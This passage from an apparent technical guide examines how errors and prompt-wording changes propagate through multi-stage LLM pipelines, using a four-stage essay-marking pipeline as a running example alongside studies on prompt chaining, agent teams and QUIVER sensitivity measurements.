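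The decision about a dispute between a reviewer and the authors was wrong 31.4% of the time when an earlier stage had classified the opinion correctly, and 47.5% of the time when it had not. But the wrongly classified opinions made up only 11% of the text and accounted for 15.7% of the wrong decisions. If the classification had been perfect, and those opinions had become as easy to judge as the rest, the overall error rate would have fallen only from 33.2% to 31.4%.

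On the path that also groups opinions, text with faults from earlier stages contained 3.2% of the final errors, but only two entries had such faults, so this figure means little.

Even the 16-point gap may exaggerate the effect of propagation. All the decisions were correct for 48% of the papers and all were wrong for 18%, so errors clustered in particular papers. A confusing review can mislead both the classifier and the later decision, without one mistake causing the other. Some of the errors may also be the students' mistakes. Deng and colleagues think the students tended to side with the reviewer when the meta-review was negative, and the pipeline agreed with the students on 50% of the text for rejected papers and 80% for accepted ones.

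The difference from the financial pipeline is probably due to the evidence available at the last stage. In Deng and colleagues' peer review pipeline, the model that settles a dispute still has the reviewer's comment, the authors' reply and the meta-review even when the subject label is wrong, whereas the financial Writer had only the wrong number. Most of the errors in the peer review pipeline started at the final step, which was also the hardest because the model had to settle technical disputes from a short summary.

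### Do errors grow or shrink along a chain?

Errors can become rarer as text moves along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer general knowledge questions in turn, on topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved one. The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, using a list of reference facts and a model's judgement.

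In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. In chains of two, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which longer chains remove unsupported claims but also lose some correct detail.

Most of that pattern could come from the choice of models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for the first position, and Llama 3 70B's equals the score for the third. GPT-5.3 therefore seems always to have gone first and Llama last, so a longer chain also meant a different final model.

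A separate test that varied the order of the models gives a fairer comparison. When GPT-5.3 went last in a chain of three, its answers scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it went first. So errors shrank along the chain, but by about a fifth instead of the third that the main result suggests. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, so the apparent loss of accuracy looks like a difference between GPT-5.3 and Llama.

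They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The table shows what happened to them.

| What the next model did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 35.2% |
| Left an error as it was | 21.3% |
| Weakened an error | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made an error worse | 7.3% |
| Damaged or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the claim's meaning | 1.6% |

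These models could correct errors because they had the question and knew something about the subject. In the financial pipeline, the Analyst could not get Boeing's exact costs from general knowledge. The share of planted errors also fell there, from 96.8% to 60.7% without any checks, but probably because the Writer left figures out. A falling error count is therefore a poor sign of quality unless someone also counts the correct content that disappeared.

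### Letting the essay pipeline find its own errors

CHECK is much like the end check in the financial pipeline. It comes last and can send work back only to MATCH, which cannot repair EXTRACT's mistakes. A better version would give CHECK the essay and a fourth verdict that sends the work back to EXTRACT, with a separate limit on those returns.

The gate after EXTRACT is better placed to catch errors than most, because it can compare the quotations with the essay. There is no similar reference for checking MATCH's decision that a paragraph meets a criterion, so an error there is more likely to reach the final output.

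Each stage also has to pass on any uncertainty about its output. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. Someone asks whether a contractor can have an exception to the rules on buying laptops, and the search finds rules for employees but little about contractors. If the program records that gap, it can search again or send the question to a person. If it passes on only a fluent draft, neither the next stage nor the people overseeing the system has any sign that something is missing. The "Doubt" field in EXTRACT's record can carry this warning, but only if both MATCH and CHECK receive it.

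A developer can test a pipeline with both of the methods above. Planting errors, as Singh and Pawar did, takes little effort. The developer could reverse the meaning of one point in EXTRACT's list for each of a hundred essays, then count how many final marks change and how many of the errors CHECK flags. But planted errors test only the checks, and they may not resemble the pipeline's real mistakes. To learn which stage to improve, someone has to read the output of every stage for a sample of essays, as the students did for 50 papers, and record which stage caused each wrong mark.

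## When several prompts do better than one

A pipeline can lose information each time one stage passes its output to the next, so splitting a task helps only if the benefits of separate stages outweigh those losses. A model is less likely to skip an instruction when the prompt is short. People can read the intermediate outputs, and the program can repeat a failed stage without repeating the rest.

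*A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026) gives a typical reason for splitting a task across several prompts. A team wanted the assistant Copilot to write technical specifications for connecting business software. With one comprehensive prompt, Copilot wrote plausible but generic text, silently left out sections of the template, and made design assumptions without stating them. The team then used separate phases for structure, content and validation. All the work reported after that uses the phases, so the case against the single prompt rests on the team's impression of some early attempts.

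Splitting also uses more tokens. Suppose an essay is 1,000 tokens long and the mark scheme 500. A single prompt containing both has 1,500 tokens of input. In the four-stage pipeline, EXTRACT, MATCH and CHECK each need the essay, and MATCH, SCORE and CHECK each need the mark scheme, so the total is 4,500 tokens before counting instructions and hand-offs.

A developer can avoid some of this by splitting the instructions but keeping one conversation. The model gets the prompt for EXTRACT, then the one for MATCH, and so on, with all the earlier text still in its context. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compared this with workflows that used separate agents. One model playing all the roles matched or slightly beat the separate agents and cost less, partly because the system could reuse its processing of the earlier text. This result applies only when every role runs on the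 same model. It suggests that much of the benefit of several prompts comes from giving instructions in sequence, which doesn't require separate conversations.

### The same task with one prompt and with several

Lazarev (2025), in *Prompt Chaining in Practice*, reports a 100% success rate for a chain of prompts and 50% for a single prompt at writing a digest of a month's research on education. In the chain, one prompt grouped the papers into five themes, another summarised each theme, and a third assembled the summaries into a section. The single prompt contained all of these steps.

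However, Lazarev ran the single prompt six times but the chain only once, and a chain that fails half the time would still have had a 50% chance of succeeding on that one run.

The single prompt failed three times. Twice the model wrote the five summaries but never combined them, and once it wrote a well-organised report that was off topic. A chain should prevent the first kind of failure, because it combines the summaries in a separate call. But the single prompt also had a harder task. It had to merge the themes into one analysis and cite individual papers, while the chain's last prompt only had to present the summaries in order and add a short conclusion.

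Lazarev also measured how closely the wording matched a human expert's digest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chain scored 0.507, and the single prompt averaged 0.486 over its three successful runs. Lazarev ran the chain only once, on one topic, so this difference means little.

A single prompt did better than several in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026). Six models analysed records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick to see how often departments reappoint the same people. The job had five steps, from merging 12 yearly files to plotting a regression line. A model wrote either one program for the whole job from a single prompt, or five programs from five prompts, which then ran in order. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run with the single prompt but none with five, because its second program always mishandled a file path.

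This was one mistake repeated in 40 runs, so the 0% is weak evidence about splitting in general. The models also had no chance to see an error message and try again. A pipeline with an ERROR state might well have fixed the path on the second attempt, and being able to retry one step is a main reason for splitting. Still, splitting makes this fault more likely, because separate programs have to be written to use the same file name, which is easy to do within a single program.

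Completing the job also didn't guarantee a sound result. A few of the single-prompt runs found a relationship that could pass for statistically significant but that the human analysis did not find. None of the completed multi-step runs found such a relationship.

*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps small models by shortening prompts, splitting some requests into subtasks and adding a memory. With it, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.07% across 13 benchmarks, a 12.3% improvement over the same model without the software. Because the software used these aids together, the figure does not show how much splitting contributed.

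### A planner, an executor and a critic

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested a three-stage pipeline on 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviews both and gives the final answer. In the simple version, each stage passes on little more than its current answer. In the structured version, the stages have clear roles and pass on their output in a consistent, validated format.

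Barrak concludes that unstructured pipelines do worse than a competent single model and that structured hand-offs recover the loss. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when one model worked alone and when it filled all three roles. AGIEval has exam questions, PythonIO has programming questions and LogiQA has logic questions.

| Model | Questions | Alone | Simple pipeline | Structured pipeline |
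|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AGIEval | 43.7 | 57.4 | 77.2 |
| | PythonIO | 69.3 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| | LogiQA | 67.5 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AGIEval | 58.2 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| | PythonIO | 53.5 | 61.4 | 97.6 |
| | LogiQA | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AGIEval | 92.4 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| | PythonIO | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| | LogiQA | 84.5 | 81.3 | 85.2 |

Simple pipelines did worse than a single model when that model was Gemini, the best of the three. GPT-4o and Claude did at least as well in a simple pipeline as alone, and sometimes far better.

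The structured hand-off may also explain less of the improvement than it is credited with. Claude alone answered 53.5% of the programming questions correctly, but as the planner in the structured pipelines it answered 96% correctly. The planner sees only the question, before any hand-off, so nearly all of Claude's gain on these questions must come from how the pipeline presented the question in the first call. GPT-4o's results are better evidence that the later stages help. On AGIEval it scored 43.7% alone and about 60% as planner, and the full pipeline reached 77.2%.

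Barrak also reports that the vast majority of failures that no later stage repaired began with the planner. The counting method makes this result hard to avoid, because when all three stages answer wrongly, the failure counts as the planner's simply because the planner went first. A question that is too hard for every stage therefore counts as a planning failure. The planner's output was a complete answer to the question, so the result is evidence about wrong first answers more than about faulty plans.

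Depending on the model and role, later stages corrected a wrong answer in only 1% to 10% of cases and made a correct one wrong in less than 2%. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single call.

### Comparisons with equal resources

A pipeline usually gets more calls and tokens than the single prompt it is compared with, and sometimes more documents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, discuss an argument by Ao and colleagues that such comparisons cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the extra information. They had five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and prompt template, forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though 100 questions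 are too few to detect small differences. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) proposes a similar standard, in which researchers keep the model, tools and step limits the same and report the change in both accuracy and cost.

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all, and gave each arrangement the same prompts, tools and total token budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

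- *Independent* agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- *Centralized* agents report to an orchestrator, which hands out the work and checks the results.
- *Decentralized* agents discuss the task with one another.
- *Hybrid* teams have an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

These teams differ from a chain of stages, but they also gain focused work and lose context. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the range of relative changes across the four kinds of team.

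| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

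On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%). They helped most with analysing a company, where one agent could read the regulatory news, another the official filings and a third the effects on operations, without waiting for each other. They did worst at crafting in Minecraft, where making a wall means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, in that order. Centralized teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and used their tokens on messages to coordinate this.

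The fixed budget puts teams at a disadvantage, because every message leaves less for the task. A developer willing to spend more could do better than these figures. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks per combination, so individual results on them can be off by about 20 points.

Kim and colleagues are best known for their figures on error amplification:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Error amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
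|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. The last column, calculated from the success rates, shows that independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, while the other teams failed about as often. Kim and colleagues put this ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3.

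The amplification figure also did not help predict success once the other measurements were accounted for. Oddly, independent agents have the highest value, even though they never communicate and, by the study's own count, had no coordination failures.

The teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, but their overall success rates were no better than a single agent's, except that decentralized teams scored one point higher. The lack of a larger gain was probably because checking used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

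### Where built systems break

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in over 1,600 transcripts from seven systems, most of them running models from the time of GPT-4o. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, which were test problems in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrongly describe these as failure rates "in production".

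Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 kinds, a list they call MAST. Some come from the system's design, such as an agent repeating a step it has finished. Others arise between agents, such as when one ignores another's message or guesses at an unclear request instead of asking. The rest are failures of checking, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

The failure categories don't separate design faults from model weakness, so they can't support Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's claim that 79% of the failures come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". An agent may repeat a finished step because the system keeps poor records or because the model is weak. In the purchasing experiment, turning on the model's reasoning removed much of this kind of error. Design matters too, since two redesigns by Cemri and colleagues raised success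 by 9.4% and 15.6%.

Common failures are not necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking distinguished the two groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

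*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. It classifies the errors in 3,211 failed debates. A failure to recover from a mistake occurred in 94.9% of them, and a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too early, occurred in 83.4%.

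These percentages are less striking than they look, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from a mistake. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful, because the model that labelled the errors did not know the outcomes. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

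Increasing the number of debating agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and giving them explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting the agents search for evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The later stages of the financial pipeline also lacked access to the evidence, although that pipeline was a chain rather than a debate.

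### Does the advantage shrink as models improve?

Several prompts seem to do better than one on any fixed task. In Barrak's table, the structured pipeline added 33 points to GPT-4o's score on AGIEval and about one point to Gemini's. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and an executor on 729 tasks in business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, splitting the work raised success from 72.7% to 74.8% and the cost per task from $0.56 to $0.80. With the stronger Opus 4.6, it raised success from 78.7% to 78.8% and the cost from $1.22 to $1.41.

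Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The true threshold could be well away from 45%, because they calculated it by dividing one fitted coefficient by another, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect behind the threshold also lost its significance when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The pattern did hold in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that they used as a further test. But of the three benchmarks where the single agent averaged below 45%, only financial analysis improved much with extra agents.

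Srivastava and colleagues report a contrary result. Their software estimates how complex each request is and splits only the complex ones. This added 3.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7.9% for one with 32 billion. A stronger model may make better use of a good split, though a model with 32 billion parameters is still small.

People also give stronger models harder work. Anthropic's engineer needed a pipeline to get a working game-making program, even though the models were strong by the standards of any earlier test. As models improve, the advantage of a pipeline probably moves to harder tasks.

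### Conditions that favour splitting

A task suits splitting when its parts don't depend on each other, as in the financial analysis. It also helps to have a reliable check between stages, such as a test that runs the code or a search for a quotation in the source. Without one, the developer can see the intermediate results but the pipeline can do little with them. Splitting is worthwhile only if the single prompt is failing, preferably in a way that shorter instructions would fix, for example by skipping sections.

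The essay pipeline meets these conditions only in part. Its later stages depend on earlier ones, and code can check only some of their work. A leading model given the whole essay and mark scheme in one prompt might mark just as accurately. If that prompt also required the model to list each point, quotation and criterion before the mark, a student would have something to dispute. An exam with six separate essay questions is easier to divide, because marking one answer does not depend on marking another.

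## How small changes in wording alter the result

*Prompt sensitivity* is the change in a model's output when the wording or layout of its prompt changes but the meaning does not. Its effect on accuracy ranges from almost nothing in some tests to tens of percentage points in others. In the essay pipeline, EXTRACT's prompt might ask for the student's "points", "arguments" or "claims", and that choice could affect the student's mark. A change in one stage's output also changes the next stage's input, so its effects can spread through the pipeline.

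### One character between examples

Prompts often include a few worked examples to show the model what kind of answer to give. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues changed only the character that separates one example from the next. They tried 30 characters on four open models and GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

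| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average of all separators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (ampersand) | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 41.5 (hash sign) | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (at sign) | 33.0 (question mark) | 69.3 |

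Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator. Larger models were not much steadier. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, the gap between the best and worst scores was wider for the 70B version of Llama (40 points) than for the 8B version (29 points).

The gap between the best and worst separators overstates the usual risk, because it grows with the number of separators tried. GPT-4o's score with the question mark as separator was more than four standard deviations below its average, so most separators must have done far better. All five models also date from 2024.

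Adding a line to the prompt that names the separator raised the average score across separators by 1.5 to 27.9 points, depending on the model and benchmark, although a higher average doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between separators. Training a small Llama model on text with varied separators did not help. Su and colleagues suspect this was because the training text contained no worked examples.

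### Which edits matter most

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested prompt edits on 11 small open models with up to four billion parameters. They measured how far each kind of edit moved the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. Typos moved it most, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces and stray punctuation, then synonym replacements of one to three words. In a separate test on the fixed part of the prompt, reordering words moved the hidden state more than swapping in a synonym did.

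A typo probably changes the result more than a synonym does because it breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Liu and Chu put their typos in the question or task, so the nearest equivalent in the essay pipeline is a student's spelling mistakes.

They also explain why prompts with the same meaning can give different answers. For two similar prompts, approximately,

|Δ log *P*| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖,

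where Δ log *P* is the difference in the log probability of a given next token, Δ*h* is the difference between the hidden states, and *g* measures how steeply the log probability changes with the hidden state. In an image classifier, most layers bring pictures of the same class closer together. In the language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, ‖Δ*h*‖ grew from nearly 0 to about 70.

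The formula gives only an upper bound, so the difference can be small even when the bound is high. Liu and Chu found more direct evidence by forcing the two hidden states to match at one layer, which consistently reduced the sensitivity. Their ranking of edits is based on shifts inside small models, so it is only a rough guide to which edits would change an answer.

### When the average stays the same

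Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on accuracy. The study gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with three very different prompts. One asked for the answer, another described an expert instructor and a method for eliminating wrong options, and the third demanded only a letter. No model's accuracy varied by more than 1.5 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

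The best models had little room to vary, but two small models that scored around 57% and 63% were almost as steady. All eight models reason in writing before they answer, which may make the exact wording of the prompt matter less. On a shorter test of 77 questions, one of the small models scored from 53.2% to 70.1% depending on the prompt, but this difference disappeared on the longer test. A developer who compares two prompts on a few dozen essays could easily see a gap that large by chance.

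Individual answers can change with the wording even when the average stays steady. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models on many tasks and found that 54% of the variability on single examples came from the pairing of a particular wording with a particular example. One wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. So if a developer picked the MATCH prompt with the best average, some students would still get a more accurate mark with another. Sadrieh's training methods nearly halved this variability in fully retrained models, but a developer who rents a model usually cannot retrain it this way.

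Running the same prompt several times doesn't reveal how sensitive the result is to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), two prompts with nearly the same meaning asked for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same data. Each prompt could give a very stable list across runs, yet for some models the two lists had few genes in common. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may be legitimate.

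### Rewording one stage of a pipeline

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how one stage's instructions can affect the final answer. In their pipelines, the first stage receives a maths problem and each later stage receives only the previous stage's output. They ran each pipeline again with the original problem added to every stage's input. The difference in accuracy is the loss caused by the hand-offs.

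The table shows this effect for a three-stage pipeline running Gemma 3 12B on 200 competition maths problems at temperature zero. Only the instructions for one stage varied.

| What the stage had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities, the question and "every relationship stated between them" | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |

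With five extra words in the prompt, a list lowered the score by 7.0 points instead of 36.5. The words also helped all nine models tested on these problems, and three of four on a set of simpler ones. They change what the stage has to do, so this is not strictly prompt sensitivity. But a developer could easily write either version without noticing the difference, just as one might tell EXTRACT to be brief.

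Bu and colleagues also removed the mathematical vocabulary from every stage's instructions, which is closer to a pure rewording. In the three-stage pipeline, this reduced the accuracy loss from the shorter list by 11.5 to 35 points on the seven models that had lost accuracy. In a four-stage pipeline, it increased Gemma's loss from 35.5 points to 45, so plain wording that helps in one pipeline can hurt in another.

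Some reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring programs that reject a correct answer because its format has changed. That cannot explain these results, because the program could read at least 95.5% of the answers in every test on the competition problems. Whether an answer is wrong or only in the wrong format matters less in a working pipeline, because the pipeline can't use a correct answer that a gate rejects.

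For all seven models in that test, showing a stage the original problem again helped most when that stage came after the hand-off that lost information. This is good evidence for giving MATCH the essay as well as EXTRACT's list in the essay pipeline.

### Measuring how far a change spreads

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measures how a change in one stage's output affects the other stages. It first defines a distance between two outputs of the same stage, which depends on the type of output. For a category, the distance is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they don't. For a set of documents, it is the share that the two sets do not have in common, so two sets that share 15 of 25 documents are 0.4 apart. For text, it is a program's estimate of how different the meanings are.

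The *edge sensitivity* from stage *i* to the next stage *j* is the average downstream change divided by the upstream change:

σᵢⱼ = average of (*dⱼ* / *dᵢ*),

where *dᵢ* and *dⱼ* are the distances between the two stages' outputs in a pair of runs. The average leaves out pairs where stage *i* hardly changed. A value above 1 means that the connection enlarges changes on average, and a value below 1 means that it shrinks them. To estimate the effect along a path of several stages, the developer multiplies the sensitivities.

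*Occurrence-lift* measures how often a change spreads, whatever its size. It is the chance that stage *j*'s output changes when stage *i*'s does, minus the chance that it changes when stage *i*'s does not:

λᵢⱼ = P(*dⱼ* > 0 | *dᵢ* > 0) − P(*dⱼ* > 0 | *dᵢ* = 0).

Nilayam and Nayak applied the method to two conversational systems that companies use. In the first, System P, a rewriter turns the user's message into search queries, a search stage finds documents, a planner decides what to do next, and a composer writes the reply. They ran each of 500 inputs three times at temperature zero, where identical calls can still give different outputs, and compared the runs.

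| Connection in System P | Average sensitivity | Median sensitivity | Occurrence-lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter to search | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Search to composer | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Message classifier to planner | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Planner to composer | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The two averages just above 1 are misleading because the pairs varied widely. On those connections, the change shrank in 52% to 65% of the pairs, grew to more than 1.5 times its size in 12% to 23%, and grew to about seven times in a few. Changing a single word in a query can replace some of the documents that a search returns.

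The occurrence-lift from the rewriter to the search is almost 1, so nearly any change in the queries led to different documents. The lift from the message classifier to the planner is only 0.04, because the planner's output changed almost as often when the classifier's output stayed the same. Although that connection has a sensitivity of 0.86, many of the planner's changes may have had other causes.

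Multiplying the values for each step predicted the overall effect well in System P. The product for the path from rewriter to search to composer is about 0.36, and the measured effect was 0.37. The prediction for one other path was also accurate to about 4%. The method did badly on a public question-answering pipeline, where the product of the four steps from the first search query to the final answer is 0.33 but the measured effect was 1.19. Changes could bypass some steps of that pipeline, and its second query often changed even when the first had not.

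In System Q, which sends each message to a fast model and a slow one in parallel, the sensitivities were much higher. The largest was 9.0, from the fast model to a stage that re-ranks search results. That figure may be too high. The re-ranker's output differed by 0.54 on average between runs on the same input, and the fast model's change can be as small as 0.01, so dividing one by the other can give a large ratio even if the fast model had little effect on the re-ranker.

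The stage after the re-ranker reduced changes to about a third of their size. The team suspected the re-ranker was adding variation without much benefit, so it removed the re-ranker. The final replies got better and varied less.

A separate measurement in *AgentSoV* (2026) suggests that an input's influence usually fades with distance from the failing stage. In Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, the input just before a failing stage had an average influence of about 0.40. Inputs two, three and four stages earlier had influences of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.13.

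### When the run takes another path

A change can also alter which stages run. In System P, 12.9% of the pairs of runs on the same input took different paths, for example by calling a different tool. In System Q, 25.1% did. The public question-answering pipeline has no branches, so its runs always took the same path.

QUIVER's *bifurcation threshold* is the smallest change in a stage's output that sends the run down another path. The threshold was about 0.10 for System P's planner. To find the rewriter's threshold, Nilayam and Nayak replaced its prompt with four alternatives. They saw no runs switch paths when the queries changed by less than about 0.25, but few of the replacements changed the queries by less than 0.4, so the true threshold could be lower.

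With the replacement prompts, 37.5% of the runs took a different path. This figure is not directly comparable to the 12.9%, because the researchers chose inputs on which the planner's decision was already close. The replacements also changed the queries a lot, by 0.70 to 0.75 on average.

In a typical switch near the threshold, the queries changed moderately and retrieved noticeably different documents. The planner's output then changed little overall, but the one field that decides the route was different. Someone comparing the two outputs by eye could easily miss that difference.

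The essay pipeline has the same weakness at CHECK, whose answer determines the route. If a rewording in SCORE makes its explanation sound less certain, CHECK might answer RETURN instead of ACCEPT, and the essay then goes through three more calls that may produce a different mark.

### A three-stage example

In an invented example, the sensitivity is 1.5 from EXTRACT to MATCH and 0.4 from MATCH to SCORE, which gives a product of 0.6. If a developer rewords EXTRACT's prompt and its lists change by 0.10, the average mark moves by 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 of the total, or three marks on a 50-mark essay.

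Suppose, as in System P, that the average of 1.5 combines two groups of essays. MATCH halves the change for eight essays in ten and multiplies it by 5.5 for the other two.

| | Average | Eight essays in ten | Two essays in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in EXTRACT's list | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Change in MATCH's output | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Change in the mark | 0.06 (3 marks) | 0.02 (1 mark) | 0.22 (11 marks) |

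The mark changes by one for most essays, which nobody would notice, and by 11 for a fifth of them, which could change a grade. No essay's mark changes by three. If CHECK also sends back any essay whose mark is more than ten away from the one CHECK would predict, that fifth may take a different path through the pipeline.

### Why testing stages separately misleads

Developers often test each stage separately on prepared inputs. Testing MATCH on tidy lists can make it look better than it is. Testing EXTRACT alone can miss a harmful change, because the old and new prompts might both produce good lists that MATCH marks differently. Gaps between test inputs and real ones matter more when the connection between stages is more sensitive.

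Prepared inputs also go out of date. In System P, somebody changed the search to return 20 document fragments instead of 10 but didn't update the expected answers in the tests. Those answers then covered at most half of what the search returned, so three stages looked worse than they were. Nilayam and Nayak found the cause by comparing each field of each stage's real output with the expected one. Most of the differences were in the fields that refer to fragments.

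In System P, replacing the rewriter's prompt switched the path in about 37% of runs, and so did changing the classifier's label for the type of message. The rewriter affected the path through the search results, while the label went directly into the planner's prompt. The two faults need different repairs, and a developer would need the output of every stage, not just the final result, to tell them apart.

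### What to retest after a change

QUIVER gives a rule for what to retest when one stage's prompt changes. The developer runs the stage on a fixed set of inputs before and after the change and measures how much its output changed. Each connection has a *drift budget*, the amount of upstream change above which the next stage is likely to vary more than it normally does between runs. If the output changed by less than this budget, the developer can skip retesting the next stage. Stages further along need retesting if the product of the sensitivities along the way exceeds a chosen limit, or if the change is large enough to send the pipeline down a different path.

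This could save a lot of work in a pipeline with dozens of stages. But the multiplication uses averages, which obscure the minority of cases with large effects, and Nilayam and Nayak say the sensitivities need measuring again after any large change. With four stages, it is simpler to rerun the whole essay pipeline on a fixed set of marked essays. A change to EXTRACT can affect every later stage, and a change to CHECK can affect MATCH and SCORE because CHECK determines how often they run.

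A new model version changes every stage that uses the model, even if no prompt changes. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a user's question that passes through a safety check, a classifier, a query rewriter, an answer writer and a formatter, each with a prompt that needs checking again.

The average score is a poor guide to whether a change is safe. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three benchmarks, but 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse.

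The score for following instructions exactly fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by only 0.04 when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. Such differences hardly matter to a person reading the answers, but they can cause errors in a pipeline's gates and transition rules. A small manual check in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar faults in several versions of Claude. One version wrapped its output in extra fields, another wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and some added explanations when the prompt asked only for code.

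Changing the model can also affect two prompts for the same job very differently. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models graded the relevance of search results using either of two established prompts. In nearly every model family, replacing an older version with a newer one lost far more correct grades with one prompt than with the other.

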